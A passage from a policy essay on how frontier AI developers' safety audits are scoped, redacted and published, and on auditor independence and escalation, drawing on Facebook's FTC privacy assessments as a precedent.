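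According to KPMG, which audits some of the platforms, the share of positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% between the two rounds, and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. The platforms may well have improved, but the negative share probably fell partly because BDO withheld opinions that might otherwise have been negative.

### What an auditor can almost always disclose

Many of the gaps in the DSA reports have nothing to do with secrets. An auditor can describe how many accounts it checked without naming any of them. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard list of such context, drawn from 25 earlier papers and refined in interviews with 10 experts. An audit card covers six subjects, and for each the auditor should give its reasons, assumptions and limitations. In the case of the contractor's account, it might look like this:

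| Subject | What the auditor could publish | What may need protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors | Their expertise and experience | Names of individuals |
| Scope | Who could copy the weights of the company's models, as of March, and what changes would make the result out of date | The existence of an unreleased model |
| Method | The team compared 3,000 accounts with a list of current workers and tested the mismatches | Search scripts and server names |
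| Access and resources | Two people spent three weeks on site, and the company refused one request | Details of the refused material |
| Integrity | Who chose and paid the auditor, and what other business the two companies do | Very little |
| Review | Who checked the report independently, and where readers can send corrections | Very little |

Staufer and colleagues accept that some items may be confidential in some settings, and suggest redaction as a simple remedy. But few evaluators disclose even the harmless items. Of 20 evaluation reports on advanced models from 2023 to 2025, only three gave details of how the organisation had chosen its evaluators, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those details were mostly about people recruited for comparison with the model. Seven specified the evaluators' access or resources, and none stated what would make its results obsolete.

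Those reports cover tests of models, many of them run by the developers themselves, so a company audit might do better. But secrecy doesn't explain most of the omissions well. One of the experts mentioned lack of time and a belief that technical details were enough to show quality.

The Illinois act requires several of these items, including the method and any conflicts of interest, and a company would struggle to find a legal ground for cutting them. The act doesn't require the auditor to list refused requests or give its conclusions an expiry date, but an auditor could insist on both in its contract.

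### Who should decide what to cut

The developer knows best which details are secret, but it also has the strongest motive to redact too much. The auditor knows which facts its conclusions depend on, but may not realise that a server name is sensitive. It also has a reason to favour the developer, which pays its fee. A regulator has less reason to do so, but it can judge a redaction only if it has the full text and someone to read it.

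In a sensible procedure, the developer would propose each cut, and the auditor would accept or dispute it. A regulator would settle disputes within, say, ten days, while the developer published the undisputed parts of the report. The auditor would then sign a statement that the remaining cuts don't make any conclusion misleading. Audits under the White House accord have no regulator to settle disputes, so the contract would need to name an arbitrator.

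Four safeguards would make excessive cuts easier to catch:

- **A reason for each cut.** The developer should link it to a specific passage and a permitted ground. "Commercially sensitive" at the top of a page explains nothing.
- **A description of the missing text.** "One server name" and "two paragraphs on a failed safeguard" give very different impressions of what a black bar hides. The finding's severity should stay visible.
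- **Review by someone who can read both versions.** The FRONTIER Act would let officials request this for some reports, but the Illinois act has no equivalent.
- **An expiry date.** The name of an unreleased model can appear once the model is on sale, and most details of a security hole can appear some time after the auditor has retested the repair. Instructions for growing a pathogen should stay secret indefinitely.

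The expiry of redactions is the most neglected of these. The Illinois act requires developers to keep redacted information for five years, so they could publish it later, but the act does not require them to.

Describing an unfixed security flaw can help attackers, so the developer could delay publishing the description until it has fixed the flaw. When redacting a report, the developer has to delete the sensitive text, because drawing a black box over it can leave the words in the file for anyone to copy.

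### One finding, redacted badly and well

Here is how an auditor might describe the contractor's account in its full report. The details are invented.

> The company issued the account contractor-117 to a worker from Example Staffing. For two years after the worker's contract ended, the account could still copy the weights of two models, including the unreleased Kestrel, from the server wts-04. In its published framework, the company promises to end access on the day a worker leaves. The company disabled the account on 4 March, three days after receiving our draft. On 11 March we confirmed the fix and found no similar accounts. The company keeps access logs for only 90 days, so we cannot tell whether anyone copied the weights before that.

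A developer that wanted to look good might publish this:

> The account ██████ could ██████ from the server wts-04 ██████. The company disabled the account on 4 March, three days after receiving our draft. On 11 March we confirmed the repair and found no similar accounts. ██████
>
> *Reason for redactions: confidential business information.*

This version removes the two years of exposure, the broken promise and the missing logs, and keeps every sentence favorable to the company. It also leaves in the server name, which an attacker could use. Illinois doesn't permit redactions for the stated reason, and the European Commission would reject that reason as generic.

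A better version removes four names and explains each cut where it occurs:

> An account (name removed: security) that the company issued to a contractor (supplier removed: security) stayed active for two years after the worker's contract ended. During that time, it could be used to copy the weights of two models (one name removed: trade secret, until release) from a company server (name removed: security, for review in 12 months). In its published framework, the company promises to end access on the day a worker leaves. The company disabled the account on 4 March, three days after receiving our draft. On 11 March we confirmed the fix and found no similar accounts. The company keeps access logs for only 90 days, so we cannot tell whether anyone copied the weights before the period the logs cover.

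The developer could still fairly object to publishing the fact that it deletes its logs after 90 days. While that remains true, a thief could learn from the number how long the evidence of a theft will last. The auditor could write "a limited period" instead, and restore the number once the company keeps its logs for longer.

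## When an auditor may publish or raise an alarm

The White House accord gives auditors no right to publish what they write. Whether they may depends on each company's contract, usually on its confidentiality clauses.

### How confidentiality becomes control over conclusions

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes excerpts from its contracts with outside organisations that test its models before release. The testers may publish their work for non-commercial purposes such as research if they disclose no confidential OpenAI information and get the company's written approval first. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

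The definition of confidential information is much broader than those two aims require. It covers what OpenAI tells the assessor, and also the assessor's own work product and the terms of the contract. If an auditor signed the same clause, its finding about the contractor's account would become the developer's confidential information as soon as the auditor wrote it down. If the developer then blocked the report, the auditor couldn't safely explain why, because the clause that allowed the developer to block it would be confidential too.

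Another excerpt treats a model's outputs as confidential until the company releases the model. That is reasonable for a model due out next month, but a developer that keeps its strongest model for internal use could suppress findings about it for years. One excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and allows disclosures required by law or court order. None of the excerpts lets an assessor warn a regulator on its own initiative, though the full contracts may allow this.

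The publicly known cuts look minor. Sato, a METR employee, wrote that before publishing its report on testing GPT-5, METR removed details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato wrote that the cuts didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a document METR didn't intend as formal oversight. The same terms would be harder to defend for an audit under the accord, which is formal oversight.

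A developer can also influence an audit's conclusions without a contract clause, by choosing whom to invite back. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors who depend on future access may feel pressure to avoid awkward findings or disclosures.

Evaluators impose some of the silence on themselves. METR (2026) has published extracts from its confidentiality policy, which bars staff from commenting on a developer on the basis of non-public information. The rule is sensible for informal conversation, but it also means that the public learns what METR knows only through its official reports. A developer that controls those reports therefore controls nearly everything the public can learn from METR.

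### Removing secrets, correcting facts, delaying and vetoing

A clause that requires "review and approval" can give the developer four rights at once, and only one of them is incompatible with independence.

| The developer's right | Compatible with independence? | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove secrets | Yes | The contract lists the permitted grounds, and the auditor says whether the cuts affect its conclusions |
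| Correct facts | Yes | The auditor decides whether to accept each correction |
| Delay publication | Yes | The delay ends on a fixed date |
| Veto publication | No | None would be enough |

A simple test of a developer's right to change or block an audit report is whether readers could still learn the auditor's conclusion if the developer used that right as fully as the contract allows. They could if the contract only lets the developer remove server names or correct the number of exposed models, but not if it lets the developer veto the report.

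A loosely worded contract can turn the other three rights into a veto. A delay with no end date has the same effect as a veto. OpenAI's published clause sets no deadline for the company to answer, so a developer with such a clause could block a report by not replying. A developer with a right to correct facts can also change the report's conclusions if it has the final say on what counts as a fact. The auditor can avoid this by keeping its own wording and printing the developer's objection beside it.

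The grounds for removing secrets need the most care. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a developer could remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but couldn't remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. This is a good rule, but "commercially sensitive" is vague and privilege is easy to overclaim. For example, copying a lawyer into an email about a skipped safety test doesn't automatically make the email privileged, but an auditor is badly placed to dispute a developer's claim that it does.

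Charnock and colleagues also discuss a compromise they call an exit clause, which lets the developer block the findings but still tells the public the purpose and dates of the review. They accept that this would reduce disclosure to a statement that a review took place. It is better than a secret veto, because people can ask what happened to the missing report. But a company that commissioned four reviews a year could block the worst one, and readers would see three good reports and only the purpose and dates of the fourth review.

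A developer's veto can affect a report even if the developer never uses it, because the auditor knows about it while drafting and may soften a sentence so that the developer doesn't block the whole report.

### What evaluators have obtained so far

Publication terms have improved a lot in a few years, though unevenly.

| Work | What the evaluator could publish |
| --- | --- |
| METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude | Nothing by right |
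| Assessors' tests under the OpenAI contracts quoted in 2025 | What OpenAI approved in writing |
| METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI, summer 2026 | An agreed description of the scope and terms, plus whatever non-public information OpenAI chose not to redact |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Its own text, using non-public evidence that the companies had approved |

*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* states that METR did its early work under a non-disclosure agreement, had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies about it, and that nobody should call it an audit. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR first gave each company a private report. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could use, but had no say over the final wording. Charnock and colleagues note that METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission.

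The investigation at OpenAI into the Hugging Face breach shows how much an audit can depend on the developer's goodwill. OpenAI could have redacted nearly everything of interest, but it let METR and Redwood, another AI safety nonprofit, publish a detailed account that explained the significance of the redactions. It also agreed to extra visits, which extended the work from two days to six.

In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. A month later, Reuters reported that both companies were trying to keep significant control. According to its sources, the companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone from working at two developers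 at the same time. The bar on working at two developers seems fair, but watching the evaluators would presumably discourage staff from telling them anything a manager wouldn't like.

Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

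### AEF-1 and its critics

Evaluators have tried to set common minimum conditions for their work, so that a developer can't simply hire whoever asks for the least. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, which announces the forum's launch, describes it as a network of leading independent evaluation organisations working in the public interest. The forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for access, independence and publication in outside evaluations. The forum has since endorsed evaluations from inside companies too, provided that evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties or payments that depend on the result. Charnock and colleagues adopt these conditions.

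A small nonprofit can cite AEF-1 when it refuses a bad contract. But AEF-1 is voluntary, so a developer can hire a firm that ignores it.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's independence rules have many gaps. The check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator must disclose if a competitor owns part of it, but the standard doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling it. The standard also can't stop a developer from using future access to pressure evaluators. He illustrates these gaps with a hypothetical evaluator whose sister runs the developer and, during the evaluation, offers him a job at four times his salary.

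Some of these gaps are easier to close than others. Banning job talks during an audit would have almost no downside, but excluding anyone who has recently worked for a developer would make auditors hard to find, because few people have the expertise and many of them gained it at a developer. As long as the developer chooses its own auditor, the auditor's wish for future access will give the developer influence, however the standard is worded. A contract for several years would weaken that influence.

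### Who hears the alarm, and when

An auditor who must wait three months to publish also needs a faster way to escalate findings that are urgent, such as evidence that someone is copying the model's weights, or that the company has ignored. Charnock and colleagues recommend going first to a named senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body. For exceptional cases, they would add a government body, which could receive a largely unredacted report.

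They leave open what should trigger each step. A contract could use something like this:

| Recipient | Trigger | What the auditor sends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Senior safety employee | Any severe finding | Full details, the same day |
| Board committee | The company misses a repair date or disputes the severity | The original finding, its date and the company's response |
| Regulator | Danger is imminent, or the board doesn't act within a set time | A report with enough detail to act on |
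| Public | The company won't correct a false public statement | A short correction with nothing an attacker could use |

An auditor should be able to skip the usual steps when danger is imminent. If the auditor sees in the logs that an intruder is copying the model's weights, it should call the company and the government the same day. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour referral would create a legal route for such reports, but until Congress passes something like it, the auditor has that route only if the contract provides it.

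**A missed repair date** is the easiest trigger to apply because nobody has to judge how dangerous the finding is. But Charnock and colleagues point out that, unless an assessment is continuous, evaluators may not learn of an inadequate response until the next assessment. The developer should therefore have to send proof of the repair by the due date, and the auditor should treat silence as a missed date.

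**A false public statement** differs from other findings because customers rely on it. Suppose the company promises in its framework to end access on the day a worker leaves, and the auditor finds twelve former workers' accounts still active. The company can close the accounts and fix its procedure, or withdraw the promise. If it does neither within, say, two weeks, the auditor should be free to state publicly that the promise isn't accurate. The same right should apply if the company publishes a misleading summary of the audit.

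Companies often act on an auditor's findings without a formal escalation process, which is meant for cases where a company disputes a finding instead of acting on it. The public account of METR's first assessment inside Anthropic describes no such process. During that assessment, METR identified a bug that left some of Anthropic's AI agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours.

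The board also needs an accurate record of the original risk. Desai argued in November 2026 that even a clear repair process can fail if no independent assessor has provided one. She sells such assessments, and her firm already has the accreditation she recommends for assessors, but her argument holds regardless of those interests. If the developer repairs the account before anyone records how long it was open, the board can't tell whether the repair was late or whether it solved the whole problem.

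*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) spells out the order of events, which Desai does not. Under this proposal, the auditor completes its findings, including the evidence that would show each problem is solved, before the company responds with repairs or objections. A panel of other auditors hears technical disputes, and unresolved issues stay visible in the record. If an account is exposed, though, the company shouldn't wait for the completed findings. A dated note and a copy of the logs take an hour, after which the company can disable the account.

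### The duty to report in financial audits

US financial auditors have had a legal duty to escalate since 1995, under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act. It works in stages:

1. An auditor that comes across signs of an illegal act works out whether one probably occurred. It tells management and makes sure the board's audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly trivial.
2. The auditor reports to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company hasn't taken timely and appropriate action, and the auditor expects to depart from its standard opinion or resign as a result.
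3. The company has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If the copy doesn't arrive, the auditor has one more business day to send the SEC its own report, whether or not it resigns.

The company gets a last chance to report itself, and the auditor can't withhold a report as a favour to the company. Nobody can bring a private lawsuit against the auditor over the conclusions in its report to the SEC. The SEC treats these reports as non-public, so secrets are fairly well protected under the duty to report.

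Auditors and companies rarely reach the last stages. The US Government Accountability Office counted only 29 reports to the SEC by May 2003, more than seven years after the law passed. The threat of a report may persuade companies to fix problems early, or auditors may be reluctant to conclude that a client has broken the law, but the count alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

Section 10A would need changes for AI. A forgotten user account may expose a model's weights without affecting the developer's financial statements, and many dangerous practices are legal. But California and Illinois now require large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so breaking a commitment in one can now be a violation. An audit contract could copy Section 10A's stages and replace its test of material effect with a test of serious risk to people or to the weights. It couldn't copy the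 immunity from lawsuits, because a contract binds only the companies that sign it, but the developer could promise not to sue over good-faith reports.

### Protection for people who speak up

An employee of an audit firm may disagree with the firm's decision to stay silent. California's SB 53 protects some people in this position. A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, or use a contract or policy to prevent such a report. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

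The law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A security engineer who finds the contractor's account would probably be covered. A salesperson who hears about it wouldn't be, though California's general whistleblower law might still protect them. An earlier version of the bill included contractors and unpaid advisers, but the final version doesn't, so an outside auditor is probably unprotected.

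Federal trade-secret law protects any individual, including an auditor, who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. But it gives immunity only from trade-secret claims, so the developer might still sue for breach of contract. It also doesn't cover reporting a danger that involves no suspected violation.

The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 had a whistleblower section that covered the whole industry and gave people rights they couldn't sign away. The FRONTIER Act, which took over much of that draft, leaves the section out. Critics find this odd because the bill also creates a confidential channel for any member of the public to report an incident. An employee could use the channel, but the bill wouldn't stop the company from firing them for it. The bill's sponsors could fix this by restoring the old text, preferably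 with a line naming outside auditors and their staff.

A separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025, would cover independent contractors as well as employees. It would also protect reports, like the contractor's, of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI.

Even without new laws, a contract can state that nothing in it prevents anyone from reporting a serious danger or a suspected violation to the authorities. Charnock and colleagues recommend such exceptions, along with protection from retaliation by the evaluator's own employer. A developer that refuses to include this term should have to explain why.

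### Candour and leverage

Developers fear that people will stop talking to an auditor who can publish. Charnock and colleagues note that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't see. Companies may also refuse voluntary audits. The nuclear industry's private reviewer, INPO, kept its reports secret for the same reason.

Auditors and their critics fear that companies will ignore auditors, as the operator of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant ignored the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) for years. A company can ignore criticism without consequence if nobody else will ever hear it.

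The recent record in AI gives the auditors some support. In March 2026 METR published several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and by October Anthropic was giving METR deeper access. METR then published vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI signed it as one of four assessors in November. Public criticism evidently hasn't stopped either company from working with METR. But METR is unusually well known, both companies were under heavy public pressure, and the reports went through some form of review. A smaller auditor might fare more like FTI, which X replaced after a critical audit under the Digital Services Act.

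Most of the conflict goes away if the contract keeps interview notes and employees' names confidential but lets the auditor publish its verdict, the severity of each finding and whether the company has fixed it.

The developer can still dismiss an auditor it dislikes. When US listed companies change financial auditors, they have to announce it within four business days, describe any recent disagreements with the former auditor, and file a letter in which that auditor states whether it agrees with what the company said. An AI audit contract could require the same letter, which would not need to include trade secrets.

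## How the three devices work together

A departing auditor's letter can only describe disagreements about problems the auditor found. The document package limits what an auditor can find, the remediation window can change what the auditor records, and confidentiality stops outsiders from noticing either effect. Together, the three can keep readers from learning about most of a developer's weaknesses. Suppose a hypothetical developer has 20 serious weaknesses, and its document package would reveal 12 of them. The developer repairs nine during the window, the auditor deletes those nine, and the developer redacts two of the remaining three. Readers see one weakness and can't distinguish this developer from one that had only one to begin with. The developer could defend each of these steps on its own.

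### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2011 Facebook, now called Meta, settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, that it had deceived people about the privacy of their data. The resulting 2012 order required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an outsider assess it every two years for 20 years. EPIC (2018), the campaign group whose complaints had prompted the case, reports that the FTC had to approve the assessor and that each assessment had to explain why Facebook's controls were appropriate. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC as its assessor.

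In its cover letter to the first assessment, Facebook (2013) described 13 people from PwC spending 15 weeks on site and holding more than 65 meetings. But PwC's opinion was about a statement by Facebook's management that the programme was effective, judged by "company-specific criteria" that Facebook had developed. By 2015 the programme consisted of nine assertions supported by 61 controls, according to a letter from Facebook (2015) to the FTC. This list worked much like a document package that the company had written for itself. PwC tested the controls rather than simply taking management's word, but if management had overlooked a risk, the list might contain no control for PwC to test.

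Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, calls such assessments circular because management asserts that its programme is reasonable and the assessor certifies it on the basis of that assertion. She adds that the FTC's privacy cases usually come from something a company overlooked or didn't properly disclose, which this method will rarely uncover. She found no sign in the public copies of the assessments that Facebook or Google had mapped where users' data went. At Facebook, such a map would have shown the outside developers whose apps collected the data.

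The FTC noticed one gap in PwC's report, complaining in June 2015 that it didn't show how Facebook had dealt with the companies it was buying. PwC replied in a letter addressed to Facebook, which it called "our client", and confirmed that it had left out affiliates that operated independently. The FTC asked a similar question in 2017 and, according to EPIC, accepted the answers at face value.

Facebook filed two versions of the first assessment, one confidential and one redacted. It argued that the full text would show hackers the programme's possible limitations and let competitors copy Facebook's development processes or PwC's testing methods. An AI developer could make nearly the same argument today.

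### The favourable report for 2015 to 2017

A Cambridge University researcher built a Facebook app that about 270,000 people used. The app also collected data about their friends, up to 87 million people in all, and the data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook's executives learned of the misuse in December 2015 but didn't tell the affected users at the time, according to CBS News.

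That was ten months into the period covered by PwC's third assessment. In April 2017, PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls had been "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" throughout that period. It had reached the same conclusion for the previous period, when the app was collecting the data. The scandal broke in March 2018.

The public copy of the third assessment had 54 pages, more than half of them fully redacted, and didn't make clear whether Facebook had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook’s privacy practices found no problems* (2018). Facebook may not have told PwC, or PwC may have known and decided that the misuse didn't affect its opinion. PwC may even have discussed the misuse in a passage that is now redacted. Readers can't tell which of these happened, so they don't know whom to blame.

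EPIC also notes that the assessment doesn't mention a major repair Facebook made in 2015, when it restricted the access that had let the app collect data about users' friends. EPIC worked from redacted copies, so PwC may have mentioned the change in a passage EPIC couldn't see. Facebook had no formal remediation window, but the effect on readers was the same. They saw a favourable opinion and learned nothing about the earlier exposure.

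EPIC sued for the records in April 2018. The FTC's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Opposition to Plaintiff’s Motion* (2019) states that the agency released revised copies that June after consulting Facebook and PwC. When EPIC objected to the remaining redactions, neither company agreed to release anything more, and EPIC eventually dropped its challenge.

Secrecy can't explain the whole failure, because the FTC had the confidential versions all along. The Guardian had also reported on the misuse in December 2015, so the FTC and PwC could have asked about it. In 2019 the government alleged, among other things, that Facebook had failed to maintain a reasonable privacy programme, according to the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order*. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the allegations. PwC had found that programme effective three times. But secrecy did keep out other readers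 who might have spotted the weak method. Gray spotted it from the redacted copies, but only after the scandal.

### How the 2019 order changed the assessor's job

In the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept much stricter assessments. The order addresses most of the earlier problems.

| Earlier problem | New rule |
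| --- | --- |
| PwC gave an opinion on management's statement | The assessor must look for gaps, cite specific evidence and not rely primarily on management's assertions |
| Nobody outside can tell whether PwC knew about Cambridge Analytica | Facebook must disclose all material facts, and report misuse of 500 or more users' data by outside companies within 30 days of confirming it |
| A repair could make the whole period look good | The assessor judges a changed safeguard only for the time it was in effect, and explains each change in a separate statement |
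| PwC left out independent affiliates | The privacy programme and the assessments cover WhatsApp by name |
| The assessor answered to its client | Independent directors must approve the assessor's appointment or removal, and meet the assessor every quarter without management |

The assessor must also keep its documents for five years and give them to the FTC within ten days of a written request. It can't refuse on the grounds that they contain trade secrets.

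The first report under these rules was very different. The consulting firm Protiviti found "gaps and weaknesses" and wrote that "substantial additional work is required" (Swift, 2021, *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'*). Facebook (2021) told the FTC that it had been addressing findings as they arose, but it still didn't get a clean report. The comparison with PwC is a little unfair, since Facebook had rebuilt the programme from scratch and Protiviti was judging its first six months.

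In 2023 the FTC cited the findings in the assessor's report when it alleged that Meta had not fully complied with the new order, and it proposed barring the company from making money from minors' data. In November 2026 Meta was still arguing that a federal court, not the FTC, had jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

The public learned that gaps existed, but not what they were. Swift (2021) reports in *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* that the FTC redacted Protiviti's report so heavily that it removed even the number of documents reviewed and people interviewed. Those two numbers would help readers judge the assessor's work, and it is hard to see how a hacker could use them. Wilson Sonsini (2023) found that the FTC's public allegations were also too heavily redacted to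 show which weaknesses the assessor had identified. The 2019 order greatly improved what the assessor had to examine and record, but did little to expand what the public could read.

A state case is another reason not to base an assessment on management's statements. In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had lied wilfully on 26 occasions, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*, about subjects including data privacy and the investigation of app developers that followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Meta made these statements to the public, so the verdict doesn't show that anyone lied to PwC.

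### Where the comparison with AI holds

Under the White House accord, auditors assess whether a developer's controls operate "as intended", which is close to what Facebook asked PwC to assess. The developers also choose and pay their auditors, as Facebook did. In some ways these auditors are in a weaker position than PwC was in 2012, because the accord doesn't require a government agency to approve the auditor or receive the report.

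The comparison fails in other ways, some of which favour the developers. Stolen model weights could do far more harm than a competitor seeing Facebook's privacy procedures, so AI developers have a better case for keeping some details secret. Outsiders can also test a public model's safeguards, whereas hardly anyone outside Facebook could have seen what an app developer did with the data it collected. If an AI auditor wrongly reports that a safeguard works, a customer may well prove it wrong, but outsiders cannot check a claim about who can copy the weights.

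The timing problem is worse in AI because a developer may release several models in the two years that PwC's second and third reports each covered.

### One audit, three problems

Imagine that an AI developer has three serious problems when its auditor arrives:

- A former contractor's account can still copy the model's weights. The document package contains the access policy but not the list of accounts.
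- A certain wording gets the model to help with chemical weapons. The auditor reports this in its draft, and the developer repairs the safeguard on day 20 of a 30-day window.
- Managers released a model before the results of a biosecurity test came in. The developer disputes the finding, arguing that its framework only required the test to have started.

Under the weak terms, the auditor can't ask for anything outside the package. The auditor deletes findings about problems that have been fixed, and the developer decides any disputes over facts. The board and the government receive the final report in confidence, while the developer writes a summary for the public.

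Under the strong terms, the auditor can investigate its suspicions on the developer's own machines, so it asks to see the account list. Repaired and disputed findings stay in the report, with the dates of the former and the developer's objection to the latter. The board and the government receive the final report and a dated copy of the draft, and the public receives a redacted version of the final report.

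| Reader and terms | Contractor's account | Broken safeguard | Early release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board, weak | Nothing | Nothing | Advice to clarify the release procedure |
| Board, strong | How long it was open, and whether the logs can rule out a theft | The failure, the repair on day 20 and the retest | The finding and the managers' objection |
| Government, weak | Nothing | Nothing | The same advice |
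| Government, strong | The same as the board, and a reason to check other developers that used the same supplier | The same as the board, with the wording available for inspection | The same as the board |
| Public, weak | Nothing | Nothing | "No open findings" |
| Public, strong | One severe access problem, its length and its repair | The safeguard failed until day 20, with the wording removed | The finding and the objection, without names |

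Under the weak terms, officials receive the unredacted report but learn almost nothing from it. Fixing only one device doesn't help much either. If the developer published that report in full, the public would learn only about the advice. If the auditor instead kept findings about repaired problems in the report, readers would learn about the safeguard but still not about the account, which is the most dangerous of the three problems and the easiest to repair. The scope of the package therefore deserves the most attention during negotiations, because later steps can't recover findings the auditor never made.

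Under the strong terms, more people know about the weaknesses, and the managers may be sued over the early release. If the auditor is wrong about what the framework required, the accusation is still published, and the developer has to rely on readers to take its objection seriously.

### What a clean report is worth

When a customer sees "no open findings," the likelihood that the developer is careful depends mostly on how often careless developers get the same result.

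In a hypothetical group of 200 developers, half are careful and half are careless. If 90 of the careful developers and 30 of the careless ones receive clean public reports, then 90 of the 120 clean reports belong to careful developers. A clean report therefore raises the chance that a developer is careful from 50% to 75%.

Now suppose that careless developers can erase findings by repairing them in time, and that 80 of these developers receive clean reports. Careful developers then hold 90 of the 170 clean reports, or 53%, so the customer learns almost nothing from a clean report.

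| Clean reports among 100 careful developers | Clean reports among 100 careless developers | Chance that a developer with a clean report is careful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 30 | 75% |
| 90 | 80 | 53% |
| 98 | 80 | 55% |

Careful developers would also erase their findings, but they have so few that this hardly changes the result, as the last row shows.

If each year's result were independent, three clean reports in a row would raise the chance to 96% without erasure, but only to 59% with it. The 96% figure is too high if the same auditor reviews the same package every year, because the auditor will miss the same things each time. PwC gave Facebook three favourable opinions in a row, which were much weaker evidence than three independent checks would have been.

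Confidential contract terms make the customer's problem harder. A customer who thinks the terms are as likely as not to let repairs erase findings should put the chance at about 62%. A careful developer therefore loses some of the credit it has earned. It can regain that credit without revealing any secrets by publishing the package's table of contents and the rule for repaired findings. Developers with strong terms have good reason to publish both, so customers should be suspicious of a clean report from a developer that doesn't.
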